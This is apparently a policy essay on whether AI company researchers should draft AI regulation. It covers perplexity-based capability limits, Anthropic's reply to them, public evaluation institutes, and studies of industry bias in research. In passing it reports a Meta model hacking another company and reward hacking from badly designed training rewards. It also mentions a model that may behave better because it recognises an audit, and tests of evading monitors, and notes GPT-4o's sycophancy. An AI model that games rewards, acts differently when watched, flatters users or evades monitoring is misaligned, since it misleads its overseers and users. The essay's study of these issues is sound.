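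A better test came in July, when the Trump administration was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open models. A company that wanted to exclude these rivals could have supported the ban. *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, instead published an open letter defending open weights. Meta and Microsoft signed it, as did OpenAI after some delay. Anthropic did not sign, but Amodei called a ban protectionist and ineffective.

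Amodei instead preferred limits on chip exports to China, action against distillation (training a model on another model's outputs), and stronger safety tests for all models, open or closed. Amodei also doubted the letter's claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. The critic Mike Masnick (2026) replied in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* that the company "just wants to ban everything that makes them good". Masnick has a point about chips and distillation, because those measures would hold back Chinese developers and place little burden on Anthropic. But Anthropic would also have to pass the safety tests.

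### The critics' own interests

Most of the people who accuse large developers of shutting out rivals would gain from lighter rules. Forlini notes that Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, while OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to rely less on it. Replit, a coding company that signed the letter, builds its product on other firms' models and wants those models to be cheaper.

Meta competes with all three developers. In August its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk, days after a Meta model had hacked another company (Chan and Ortutay, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*). Meta launched new open-weight models the same day. Later that month Zuckerberg reportedly called Trump to raise concerns about a national AI regulator (The Next Web, *Every binding AI review Washington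 has proposed has come back voluntary*).

Investors in start-ups also do better when new firms can enter the market cheaply. In July Sacks thought Hassabis's plan had merit and was better than direct government regulation. But by late August, according to Benzinga's *David Sacks Calls AI Regulation a 'Trojan Horse'* (2026), he was warning that a voluntary body could turn into a compulsory one that disadvantages open models.

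Some critics have no obvious commercial stake. Fight for the Future (2026), a campaign group that says it has worked to destroy Meta's business model, called Zuckerberg's essay self-serving but agreed with its defence of open source. Smaller developers complain more specifically about unequal access to the rules. In August the White House went over its framework for evaluating models with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others but would not publish it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports critics' fear that this would give some firms a head start. A rule that only large firms have read can favour them even if it is not strict.

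### Exemptions and other replies

Amodei responded to Sacks and other critics that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow down the leading companies and help smaller ones. The texts partly support this. *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI*, an earlier Anthropic proposal, suggested a revenue cutoff of around $100 million. The 2026 framework raised it to $500 million, which would exempt more of Anthropic's smaller rivals.

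Exemptions also have drawbacks. A developer that earns $400 million from AI and spends $900 million on research could release a dangerous model without having to meet any of the framework's duties. Large firms can also point to small ones when arguing against stricter rules for everyone. Writing for OpenAI in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) warns that a patchwork of state laws would divert developers' resources from safety, especially at start-ups.

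A proposal that benefits its author can still be a good one. Kahn points out that restaurant chains probably comply with regulations more easily than family businesses do, yet San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants and the public is better off with food safety rules. The comparison is a little too reassuring, because the world has only a handful of frontier developers, and losing a few of them would matter more than a few restaurants closing in a city.

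Companies may also want rules so they know what the government will allow. On 12 June the White House put export controls on two Anthropic models, and later that month it pressed OpenAI to limit a launch to about 20 approved partners. Executives then asked for a formal process, according to The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026). This could help explain Altman's and Hassabis's proposals, but not Amodei's, which appeared two days before the controls.

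Large firms also disagree about what they want. Meta, one of the largest companies in the world, opposes a regulator that Anthropic wants. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic also disagreed with other companies over a state safety bill. Raising rivals' costs may suit the companies that are ahead, but it doesn't help a large company trying to catch up.

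### Telling exclusion from leniency

If company authors write rules to exclude rivals, the rules are likely to cover smaller firms and open-weight developers. They are also likely to rely on duties with high fixed costs, preferably ones that the authors' employers already carry out, and to avoid penalties that grow with revenue. Once the rules take effect, some small developers are likely to close or stop training large models.

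The view that company authors weaken rules predicts narrow coverage, self-assessment and little publication. It differs most clearly from the exclusion theory on who is covered. A company that wants a weak rule will try to raise the thresholds, as experts told Wei and colleagues some firms did with the EU's AI Act, while one that wants to exclude rivals will try to lower them or remove the exemptions. Anthropic's framework fits the exclusion theory poorly on both coverage and its revenue-based fines. Its reporting duties fit well, because Anthropic already publishes system cards and a safety framework.

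FINRA's record suggests how one rule can do both kinds of harm. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) cites a consultancy, SLCG, that found at least 13 brokerages that deserved a "restricted" label warning off investors. In its first year with the power to apply the label, FINRA gave it to none. Some larger brokerages also find it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to comply, according to a former FINRA enforcement chief, but a small brokerage could not survive many fines of that size.

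## The case that lawmakers need authors from inside the companies

Defenders of company authors doubt the assumption, shared by both criticisms, that lawmakers could write a good rule without them. A rule on testing AI models has to fit how developers train them, what the tests find, how the models fail and what each precaution costs, and companies keep much of this to themselves. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says "the world can't see what's going on inside AI labs". A legislature that guesses can set a threshold too low and burden harmless models, or too high and exempt dangerous ones, even without lobbying. Defenders need not claim that company researchers are impartial, only that an expert with a stake in the rule, whom others can correct, is more useful than no expert. The European Commission defends industry majorities on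 standards committees on similar grounds.

Universities can supply only some of the expertise lawmakers need. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture* (Aitken, Abdalla and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that industry's share of large AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. It also reports that 87 of 100 papers sampled from a 2022 conference on language processing used a pretrained model, nearly all of which come from companies. *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research* (Hagendorff and Meding, 2020) examines almost 11,000 papers from three leading conferences between 2015 and 2019. It finds that companies were, on average, about two years ahead of universities in publishing on topics that became fashionable. Lawmakers could have learned about this published work without consulting its authors, but not about work the companies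 chose not to publish.

Rules can miss their targets for reasons other than ignorance. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 did not apply to a hack involving OpenAI. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, says the gap was a mistake. Governor Newsom signed SB 53 after vetoing Wiener's broader bill, SB 1047, and better technical advice might not have changed his mind about the veto.

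### A limit measured in perplexity

A proposal from November 2026 shows what an insider can contribute. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that AI developers should compare their progress by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Eight days later, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how intelligent their systems become. Developers would need safeguards in place before each step up, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

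Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a huge amount of text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks and the training process rewards good results. Perplexity measures the outcome of the first stage. For a text of N tokens that the model has not seen, the formula is:

perplexity = exp( −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N )

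Here p₁ is the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came first, p₂ the probability it assigned to the second, and so on. *understanding perplexity in language model evaluation* works through a text of three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Their natural logarithms add up to −3.507. Dividing by three and changing the sign gives 1.169, the log-perplexity, also called the pretraining loss. The perplexity is e to the power of 1.169, or about 3.2. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 3.2 equally likely tokens. A better model might have assigned the same tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, for a perplexity of about 2.0.

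overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of the figures that Pachocki released. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the number of equally likely choices fell from 2.7 to 2.5 and then to 2.1. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70, or roughly two choices, but does not know what they will be.

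Perplexity covers many abilities at once, reaches a ceiling more slowly than an ordinary benchmark, and can be measured before reinforcement learning begins. Pachocki proposed "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would promise not to cross until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One possible milestone is a successor to the monitors that check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. The limits would be an industry standard, but a legislature could write a perplexity limit into law, as California did with a compute threshold.

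No outsider could have published these figures, and Pachocki acknowledged that they give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. Outsiders can't easily check them either, because OpenAI measures the loss on its own codebase.

### Kaplan's reply

On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the equivalent figures for Claude. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, called loss "an excellent research tool" but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology publication 机器之心, sets out the argument and many of the numbers.

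The first drawback is that perplexity doesn't reflect improvements from reinforcement learning. The table compares four OpenAI models, with capability scores from Anthropic's in-house version of an index that combines many benchmarks. The last column applies a made-up limit that bars any model with a log-perplexity below 0.89.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score | Under a limit of 0.89 |
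|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | Allowed |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | Allowed |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | Allowed |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | Barred |

The limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, also notes the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 and attributes much of it to reinforcement learning. Anthropic's own models show a smaller version of the same effect. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet each had a loss of 0.279, while their capability scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

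Kaplan also objects that developers could easily manipulate perplexity. They could make the loss look worse without harming the finished model by changing how the learning rate falls towards the end of pretraining, or by adding a second training objective. Customers don't buy a model for its pretraining loss, so a bad figure does the company almost no harm. A developer could look worse on a broad capability index only by selling a worse product or lying about it.

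Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give a cruder example of manipulation in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that never produces the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it gives any token containing a Z a probability of zero. Even lowering the probability of the last token in the three-token example from 0.2 to 0.0001 would have raised the model's perplexity from 3.2 to about 41.

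The third drawback is that a limit on pretraining could push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier. Anthropic runs thousands of training environments, and a badly designed reward in one of them can teach a model to chase scores by unwanted means. As evidence, Kaplan released results from automated audits of four models with the same later stages of training. Scores for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, fell as the models got larger, from 3.19 to 3.10, 2.79 and 2.67. Kaplan called this evidence preliminary. The largest model was also the most likely to notice that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better only because it recognised the audit.

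Kaplan accepts that stronger pretraining also has a safety drawback. OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves monitors less to read. Kaplan would therefore keep loss as an early warning and combine it with capability scores after training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI research the AI does itself.

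Anthropic's most useful disclosure for lawmakers was that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ training operations, the threshold in both California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) relays Anthropic's clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning. Kaplan added that a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ operations in a single training run.

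### Knowledge and interest in one document

The disclosure about compute is strong evidence for the defenders. Outsiders had tended to overestimate how much compute Anthropic used, so a legislator relying on their figures could have believed that a rule covered models it missed. The disclosure also fits poorly with the theory that company authors want narrow rules, because Anthropic had been asking since June for a threshold of 10²⁵, which would cover more of its own models.

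But the word "most" is consistent with Anthropic's largest models using more than 10²⁶ operations, as the commenter Vladimir Nesov pointed out in the discussion under backslashN's post. Lawmakers would want to know which models fall below that line and by how much. Anthropic chose how much to reveal, and they cannot find this out from Kaplan's post.

Both companies also had something to gain from the choice of measure. OpenAI's limit would not restrict reinforcement learning, at least if it relied on perplexity alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, infers from Pachocki's graph that almost all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from training after pretraining. OpenAI would also have had some room to improve before reaching a limit in the range Pachocki mentioned. Its unreleased November model had a loss of 0.732, down 0.029 from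 GPT-6.2 Astra. Another drop of that size would bring the loss to 0.703, still just above a limit of 0.70.

A badly designed limit could also have counted against Anthropic unfairly. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, wrote that Anthropic splits text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its perplexity per token. Suppose one model treats a word as a single token and gives it a probability of 0.25, while another splits it into two tokens and gives each a probability of 0.5. Both give the whole word the same probability, but the first has a perplexity of 4 and the second a perplexity of 2. A limit on perplexity per token would therefore have made Anthropic's models look closer to the line than they were. Measuring per character instead largely removes the problem, and OpenAI staff quickly replied that an adjustment would not be hard.

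Kaplan's objections also served Anthropic's interests. Its strongest internal model scored 186.3 on the in-house index, against 176.4 for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, although Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration and GPT-6.2 Astra in its public one. A strict cap on pretraining could have slowed a company whose loss had fallen sharply during 2026. The audit results, which only Anthropic could have produced, supported leaving pretraining alone.

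Self-interest is not the whole explanation. Based on the published scores, a limit using the capability index that Kaplan preferred would also have applied to Anthropic first. Four days earlier, Amodei had announced that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, which would be odd if its main concern was freedom to pretrain. A sceptic could still say that a single number is easier for outsiders to enforce than Kaplan's combination of measures.

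Rivalry between companies led to part of the proposal being corrected in less than two weeks. Kaplan used OpenAI's figures to show where OpenAI's measure failed, and published enough about Claude for others to check whether the measure fails there too. Rivalry works less well as a check when the companies want the same thing. Two developers with opposite interests in how to measure a model may still both want low fines.

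### What outsiders could work out

Much of Kaplan's argument was public before 4 December. On the day Pachocki's essay appeared, Zach Stein-Perlman commented under Davidmanheim's post that developers could easily raise perplexity while barely harming the capabilities they cared about, and that a limit on pretraining would not affect later training. On 30 November, Mowshowitz listed the failure to measure later training as one of two obvious problems. Larsen and colleagues discussed that failure and the gaming of perplexity on 2 December. Pachocki had also warned that perplexity did not capture advances outside pretraining.

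Outside scholars had seen a related problem nearly two years earlier. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains why compute thresholds suited the years when companies improved models mainly by scaling up pretraining. Regulators could track chips and energy, then estimate what a training run would produce using scaling laws, which relate a model's inputs to its performance. Although this criticism came from outside the companies, one of the studies it relies on is a 2020 article on scaling laws by Kaplan and researchers at OpenAI.

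Outsiders also made good use of the figures once they had them. Two days after Pachocki's essay, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published an analysis. According to 机器之心, METR found that OpenAI's loss had been falling about 4 to 10 times faster since early 2026, without a similar acceleration in capability scores. Other critics found possible faults but needed more data to confirm or rule them out. According to Mowshowitz, the philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of OpenAI's graph was a measurement artefact, and OpenAI admitted it had only a small amount of text for the test.

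The work, then, required a job at an AI company for its data but not for its reasoning. Lawmakers could require companies to hand over data without letting their employees draft the rule. Knowing what to ask for is harder to replace. A legislature in 2023 could have demanded every developer's training compute and received accurate answers without asking how much of a model's ability came from reinforcement learning.

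Giving independent researchers access to a company is one way to get that knowledge without relying on authors from inside it, but METR's experience shows that the company may limit what those researchers can publish. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR saw internal evidence about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. METR could publish its broadest conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Its stated aim was "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

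That reason may be sincere, since a published training secret could help a competitor. But the company decides when to release the information. The commentator Nathan Calvin, who said he had no inside information, suspected that the unredacted report contained Anthropic's perplexity scores. If so, the company withheld them from an independent assessment in early November and released them a month later in an article making its own case. Nobody has confirmed his suspicion. A regulator could avoid the problem if it had the legal power to see the figures in confidence and staff who understood them.

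### Public institutes

Britain and the United States have built public teams to do this work. Britain's AISI writes its own tests and in 2024 released Inspect, free software for testing models. The American centre, CAISI, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Both can test any publicly available model, and they have the most freedom with open-weight models, which they can run on their own computers. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of open-weight models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The estimate of how far open models trail closed ones also comes from a government body, AISI, rather than a developer.

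Testing an unreleased or closed model requires the developer's cooperation. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily signed agreements giving the American institute access to their major new models before and after release. An institute may also need a version without the usual safeguards, because a model that refuses to help with a cyberattack may still be able to help with one.

Checking a perplexity limit would require even more access. Larsen and colleagues think a third party, such as an institute, could fairly easily assemble a secret text for the test. The institute would then need the model as it was before reinforcement learning, which developers of closed models do not normally release, and the probability that model gives to each token. To catch manipulation, auditors would have to read the training code and data, and might need to train the model a little further to bring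 out abilities its developer had hidden. For a closed model, the institute would need the company's help with every step except assembling the text.

The institutes have also relied on people who learned the work at AI companies. At AISI they include Jade Leung, chief scientist Geoffrey Irving and research director Christopher Summerfield. In April 2024 the US Commerce Department named Paul Christiano, who had led OpenAI's language model alignment team, head of AI safety at the American institute. The other four people appointed to its leadership that day came from universities and government. Christiano had left OpenAI in 2021 to found a non-profit, the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR.

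These names show that an expert can leave a company and keep the knowledge gained there, though they are not a full count of senior staff. The separation from the companies may not last. Elizabeth Kelly, the American institute's first director, joined Anthropic in 2025, and officials who hope for such a job have a reason to stay on good terms with the companies they test. Governments can also lose expertise by ruling out former company staff, as the Trump administration did with Collin Burns.

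Expertise also becomes outdated quickly. Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 and Leung left in 2023, before the company released o1 and o3, the models that show most clearly why perplexity is a poor guide to capability. Former employees still know which questions to ask about a new training method, but they depend on current employees for the answers.

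## Whether company researchers write differently from others

All three views of company authorship involve assumptions about what company researchers write, some of which can be checked. Researchers have compared company and university papers by subject and citation count, and in medicine also by conclusions. Nobody appears to have compared how strict the two groups' legal proposals are.

### The subjects companies choose

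Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, compared five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six leading American universities. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. They used keywords and OpenAI's models to pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, then sorted these by subject. They divided credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, so a company that employed two of a paper's four authors got half the credit for the paper and half its citations.

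By this count, safety and reliability made up about 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'. The companies concentrated on alignment (getting a model to behave as people intend) and testing, both of which mostly take place before a model's release. Universities paid far more attention to ethics and bias. Policy and governance was a low priority for the companies throughout.

Strauss and colleagues worry most about what happens after release, when people rely on a model for medical advice or use it to spread false stories. They searched titles and abstracts for words related to eight such subjects. They found matches in 67 company papers, or 4% of the companies' generative AI papers, and in 217 university papers, or 6%. The table gives their counts by subject, with rates calculated from totals of 1,527 company papers and 3,578 university papers.

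| Subject | Company papers | Per 1,000 | University papers | Per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, including hallucinations and coding errors | 24 | 15.7 | 28 | 7.8 |
| Medicine | 9 | 5.9 | 53 | 14.8 |
| Finance | 9 | 5.9 | 36 | 10.1 |
| Misinformation | 8 | 5.2 | 53 | 14.8 |
| Disclosure, auditing and standards | 7 | 4.6 | 15 | 4.2 |
| Persuasion, addiction and flattery | 6 | 3.9 | 16 | 4.5 |
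| Advertising and hiring | 5 | 3.3 | 16 | 4.5 |
| Copyright | 2 | 1.3 | 3 | 0.8 |

The overall gap between companies and universities is small, and it comes mainly from medicine, misinformation and finance. Companies published on accuracy at twice the universities' rate, perhaps because customers complain about wrong answers. The two rates are nearly the same for disclosure and auditing, the subjects closest to accountability law, although seven papers are too few to conclude much from.

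A summary by the same researchers, the AI Disclosures Project's *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers…* (2025), makes the gap sound much larger. It says that 96% of the companies' safety work stops at concerns that arise before release, but that figure is a share of all their papers on generative AI, about five-sixths of which are not about safety.

The sorting was also rough. A search for "finance" finds papers on both using AI in banks and the harm it might do there, and only 18% of the finance papers counted as safety research. Each safety paper could belong to only one subject, so several on sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter its users, ended up under alignment. Strauss and colleagues used two AI models to check the papers on testing, and these classified only 15–35% as dealing substantively with models already in use. The proportion was about the same for companies and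 universities.

Companies hold the records of how people use their models, so a lack of data can't explain why they publish so little on these subjects. Strauss and colleagues think the records are part of the reason, because they could reveal bias or leaks of private data and be used as evidence in court. The journal version, *Real-world gaps in AI governance research* (2026), also cites concern about existential risk, the possibility that AI could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. If so, the difference would come more from belief than from commercial interest, and the same belief has influenced university centres.

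In spring 2025, users complained that an update had made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter them, and OpenAI acknowledged that its release tests hadn't tracked sycophancy. It was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but hadn't yet made that research part of its release process. These facts fit two explanations. The AI Disclosures Project blames competition for users, while Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher it quotes, considers the episode an honest technical mistake.

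Other researchers cite company papers much more often than university papers. The five companies' papers on generative AI had 119,845 citations, an average of 78 per paper, while the six universities' papers had 78,858, an average of 22. In safety and reliability, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations than any of the universities. Strauss and colleagues also found that, after accounting for subject, a company paper had about 4.5 times the odds of being among the most-cited 1%.

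Citations measure attention from other researchers, and a paper about a famous model will attract attention whatever its quality. But a legislative aide who starts with the best-known safety papers will read a lot about testing models before release and much less about how those models affect people afterwards. This could influence which duties end up in a bill, even if no company author has recommended lenient ones.

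### Ties that author lists leave out

Strauss and colleagues classified authors by the institution they listed, so a professor with a company grant counted as a university author. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* looked for such hidden ties in 295 papers from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. The researchers searched public records for authors who had worked for Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, received money from them or written papers with their employees. They counted a tie only if it fell within the journal's disclosure period of three to five years.

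Only 8% of the papers listed a company employee as an author, and 20% mentioned a company tie anywhere in the text, but the search found ties for 49%. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie that the journal's rules covered.

Many of these ties were weak. The most common kind was an earlier paper written with a company employee, and a grant from Google counted even if the new paper was about X. A paper counted as tied if even one of its authors was, which helps explain why half of the papers had ties but only 21% of the 1,210 authors did. The stronger ties were concentrated in a tenth of the authors, who accounted for 79% of all the years of company funding and collaboration.

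The researchers also checked the search against the CVs of academics who had edited the papers, and found that public records showed only 14% of the years in which companies had funded those editors. About a third of the papers with an academic editor had one with a recent company tie. After adding an estimate for anonymous reviewers, based on the few who had agreed to be named, the researchers concluded that only about one paper in five was free of company ties at every stage.

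Papers with and without company ties also differed in subject. The researchers sorted the papers into five groups by the earlier work they cited. Company ties were unusually common in the group on why people share misinformation, which includes many experiments on people sharing false headlines. Such experiments draw attention to users' choices. Ties were unusually rare in the group on platform dynamics, which is more likely to reveal harm from the platforms themselves.

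We would expect this pattern if companies steered research away from their products, but also if they funded scientists who already preferred to study users. The data can't distinguish the two. The pattern also didn't extend to every sensitive subject. Mental health is now the subject of lawsuits against the platforms, yet papers on it were about as likely as the average paper to have company ties.

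The finding about disclosure matters most for AI law. An aide who read all these papers for signs of a company tie would have missed more than half of the papers that had one, and such ties are no easier to see in AI policy. The exact rates may not apply to AI policy papers, because many appear as reports or preprints without a journal's disclosure rules. The difference in subjects is harder to apply, since an experiment on sharing headlines contains no legal recommendations.

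In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues (2025) used the acknowledgements in 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022 to identify who funded the work. The share with company funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. Between 2018 and 2022, 12% of company-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of those with other funding and 2% of those with none.

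Company-funded papers also tended to cite recent work and showed a slight preference, about 2%, for citing other company-funded papers. That is too little to suggest that they cite mainly each other. The data leave out NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, and end before most of the current debate about AI law. They may also count some company papers as unfunded, since staff researchers may see no reason to thank their own employer for funding.

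*Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) cites earlier studies that found AI research increasingly concentrates on a few tasks and methods, especially when company authors take part. This too is a difference in what people study, with no obvious connection to how strict a law they would want.

Comments to government agencies are closer to lawmaking, and companies don't look especially self-promoting in them. In the American comments that Tran and colleagues analysed, 16% of the research businesses cited was their own, against 40% for universities. Self-citation is more likely at a large university, because a professor who cites any colleague there counts as citing the university's own work. When businesses cited their own research, 64% of it was in preprints that had not been peer reviewed, compared with 39% for universities.

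### Results and conclusions in medicine

Medicine has much better evidence on whether authors' interests change their conclusions, because thousands of drug trials address roughly the same question and have named sponsors. Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017), in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, combined 75 earlier comparisons for Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. These covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

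| What the review compared | Industry-sponsored relative to other studies | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the product works | 1.27 | 1.17–1.37 |
| Favourable conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19–1.51 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64–2.93 |
| Conclusions that agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70–0.98 |

The first figure means that if 60 of 100 independently funded studies found that a product worked, one would expect about 76 of 100 sponsored studies to do so. The result for harms is too uncertain to show a difference, since its interval runs from well below 1 to almost 3. The last row comes from only six papers, but it suggests that sponsored studies are less likely to reach conclusions that match their own results.

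Lundh and colleagues concluded that standard checks of study quality could not explain the industry bias. Sponsors can influence a study in ways those checks don't cover, for example by testing their drug against a weak alternative. They may also have good reasons to expect success, since a company that screens its drugs carefully is unlikely to pay for a large trial of a hopeless one.

*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* (Siena et al., 2023) examined 409 industry-sponsored trials. The results favoured the sponsor in 301 of the 329 trials that had an author from industry (91.5%), and in 63 of the 80 that did not (78.8%). All the trials had industry funding, so funding alone can't explain the gap. However, companies may assign their own staff to the trials they expect to succeed.

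The results from animal research are less straightforward. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* combined experiments on whether statins, a group of cholesterol drugs, protect animals against clogged arteries. The studies without industry sponsors found larger benefits, yet 18 of the 19 sponsored studies with a stated conclusion favoured the drug, compared with 21 of the 28 others. That difference could be due to chance, as its confidence interval just includes no difference, but the sponsored studies clearly didn't reach their favourable conclusions by reporting larger effects.

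Company papers on AI law warrant caution. A doctor who distrusts the conclusion of a drug trial can check the results, but a legislator reading a proposal for model testing has much less to check, because no experiment can determine how large a fine should be or who should choose the auditor. Authors therefore rely more on judgement, which leaves more room for their interests to influence what they propose.

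We can learn little about AI policy, however, from the size of the effect in medicine. A drug company nearly always wants its drug to look effective, while AI developers want different things from regulation, as their dispute over perplexity showed. One developer might benefit from a conclusion that supports a strict rule.

### What employers allow their staff to publish

Because company researchers usually need permission to publish, even a perfect comparison of published papers would miss whatever their employers held back. In the best-known dispute, in late 2020, Google asked Timnit Gebru, who co-led its ethical AI team, to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove its employees' names. Gebru objected and set conditions for staying. Google said it had accepted her resignation, while she said it had fired her.

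Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, said "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" had ignored too much relevant work. The paper came out in 2021 and became one of the most widely discussed on the subject. The case is unusual because readers can see the published paper and judge whether Google's scientific objections justified withdrawing it. They can't do that when an author abandons a paper after an internal review.

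Recent disputes have more often been about evidence than opinions. Examples include Meta's allegedly suppressed research on children in virtual reality and the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment. Meta cited minors' privacy, and Anthropic cited the risk of helping competitors. Both reasons are plausible, but a company that wanted to hide something embarrassing could also use either one.

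Strauss and colleagues found that Google DeepMind published far fewer papers on generative AI in 2024 than in 2023. They cite the journalists Heikkilä and Morris, who suggest that the company may be deliberately publishing less for competitive reasons. DeepMind had also become more of a product organisation, with responsibility for Google's Gemini models, so its researchers may have had less to publish. Output also fell noticeably at Microsoft and three of the universities, so secrecy is less likely to be the whole explanation.

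Withholding the results of a failed safety test could change what a legislature requires, while withholding a new training method may do little harm to a debate about law. Counting papers doesn't distinguish between these cases. To know how often companies withhold failed safety tests, outsiders would need a list of what companies had refused to publish and why.

### Comparing the strictness of proposals

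The closest evidence on strictness comes from what organisations tell governments. In 2020 the European Commission consulted on its plans for AI regulation and asked how important it was to have mandatory requirements on matters such as record-keeping, human oversight and liability. On a scale from 1 to 5, EU-based businesses rated the importance of these requirements at about 4.2 on average, academic institutions at about 4.5, and consumer groups and other NGOs at about 4.7. Technology firms did not differ clearly from other businesses.

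Businesses wanted somewhat lighter rules but still called the requirements important. Most were not AI developers, and they answered the questions well before the debate about frontier models. A business can also easily support "human oversight" on a questionnaire while hoping the law defines it narrowly.

American companies' views were similarly mixed in 2025, when the government asked for ideas for its AI Action Plan. *The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025) found that the private sector broadly supported light-touch regulation but was "far from monolithic". Civil society groups put more emphasis on reducing risks and holding companies accountable. These are organisations' official positions, and a staff researcher may write something different in a paper.

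Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) present a tool for comparing policy texts in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*. It scores AI policies on how much they address five goals, including safety, national security and competition. They built it from 91 policies and interviews with 24 experts, then tested it on 883 American government documents. Because the tool measures emphasis, a bill can score highly on safety while imposing little penalty. One of the experts suggested adding enforcement to every set of criteria. The test also excluded documents by private companies.

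A proper comparison could use the five questions about stringency. Responses to requests for public comment would be a good starting point, because companies, universities and campaign groups answer the same questions at about the same time. Tran and colleagues have already collected many of these responses, but did not record which policies each one supported. Researchers could select the responses that propose duties for AI developers and add policy papers on the same subjects.

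They would then have to establish each author's ties from CVs and funding records as well as listed affiliations. Current employees, former employees, people with grants or shares, and people with no known tie should form separate groups. They would also need to check whether each proposal would cover the author's company.

An assistant would first remove names, logos and phrases such as "our models" from the texts. Two people would then separately score each proposal from 0 to 4 on each question. For "who checks", they might give 0 for nobody, 1 for the developer, 2 for an auditor the developer hires, 3 for an auditor the regulator chooses and 4 for a regulator with full access to the model. A proposal that didn't address a question should get no score for it rather than 0, because a paper about thresholds may not cover fines.

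The scores should stay separate. OpenAI's plan for pre-release evaluations by CAISI would score well on who checks, but CAISI could only recommend changes, and a total score would hide this weakness. Separate scores, especially the score for who is covered, would also help distinguish the weakening theory from the exclusion theory.

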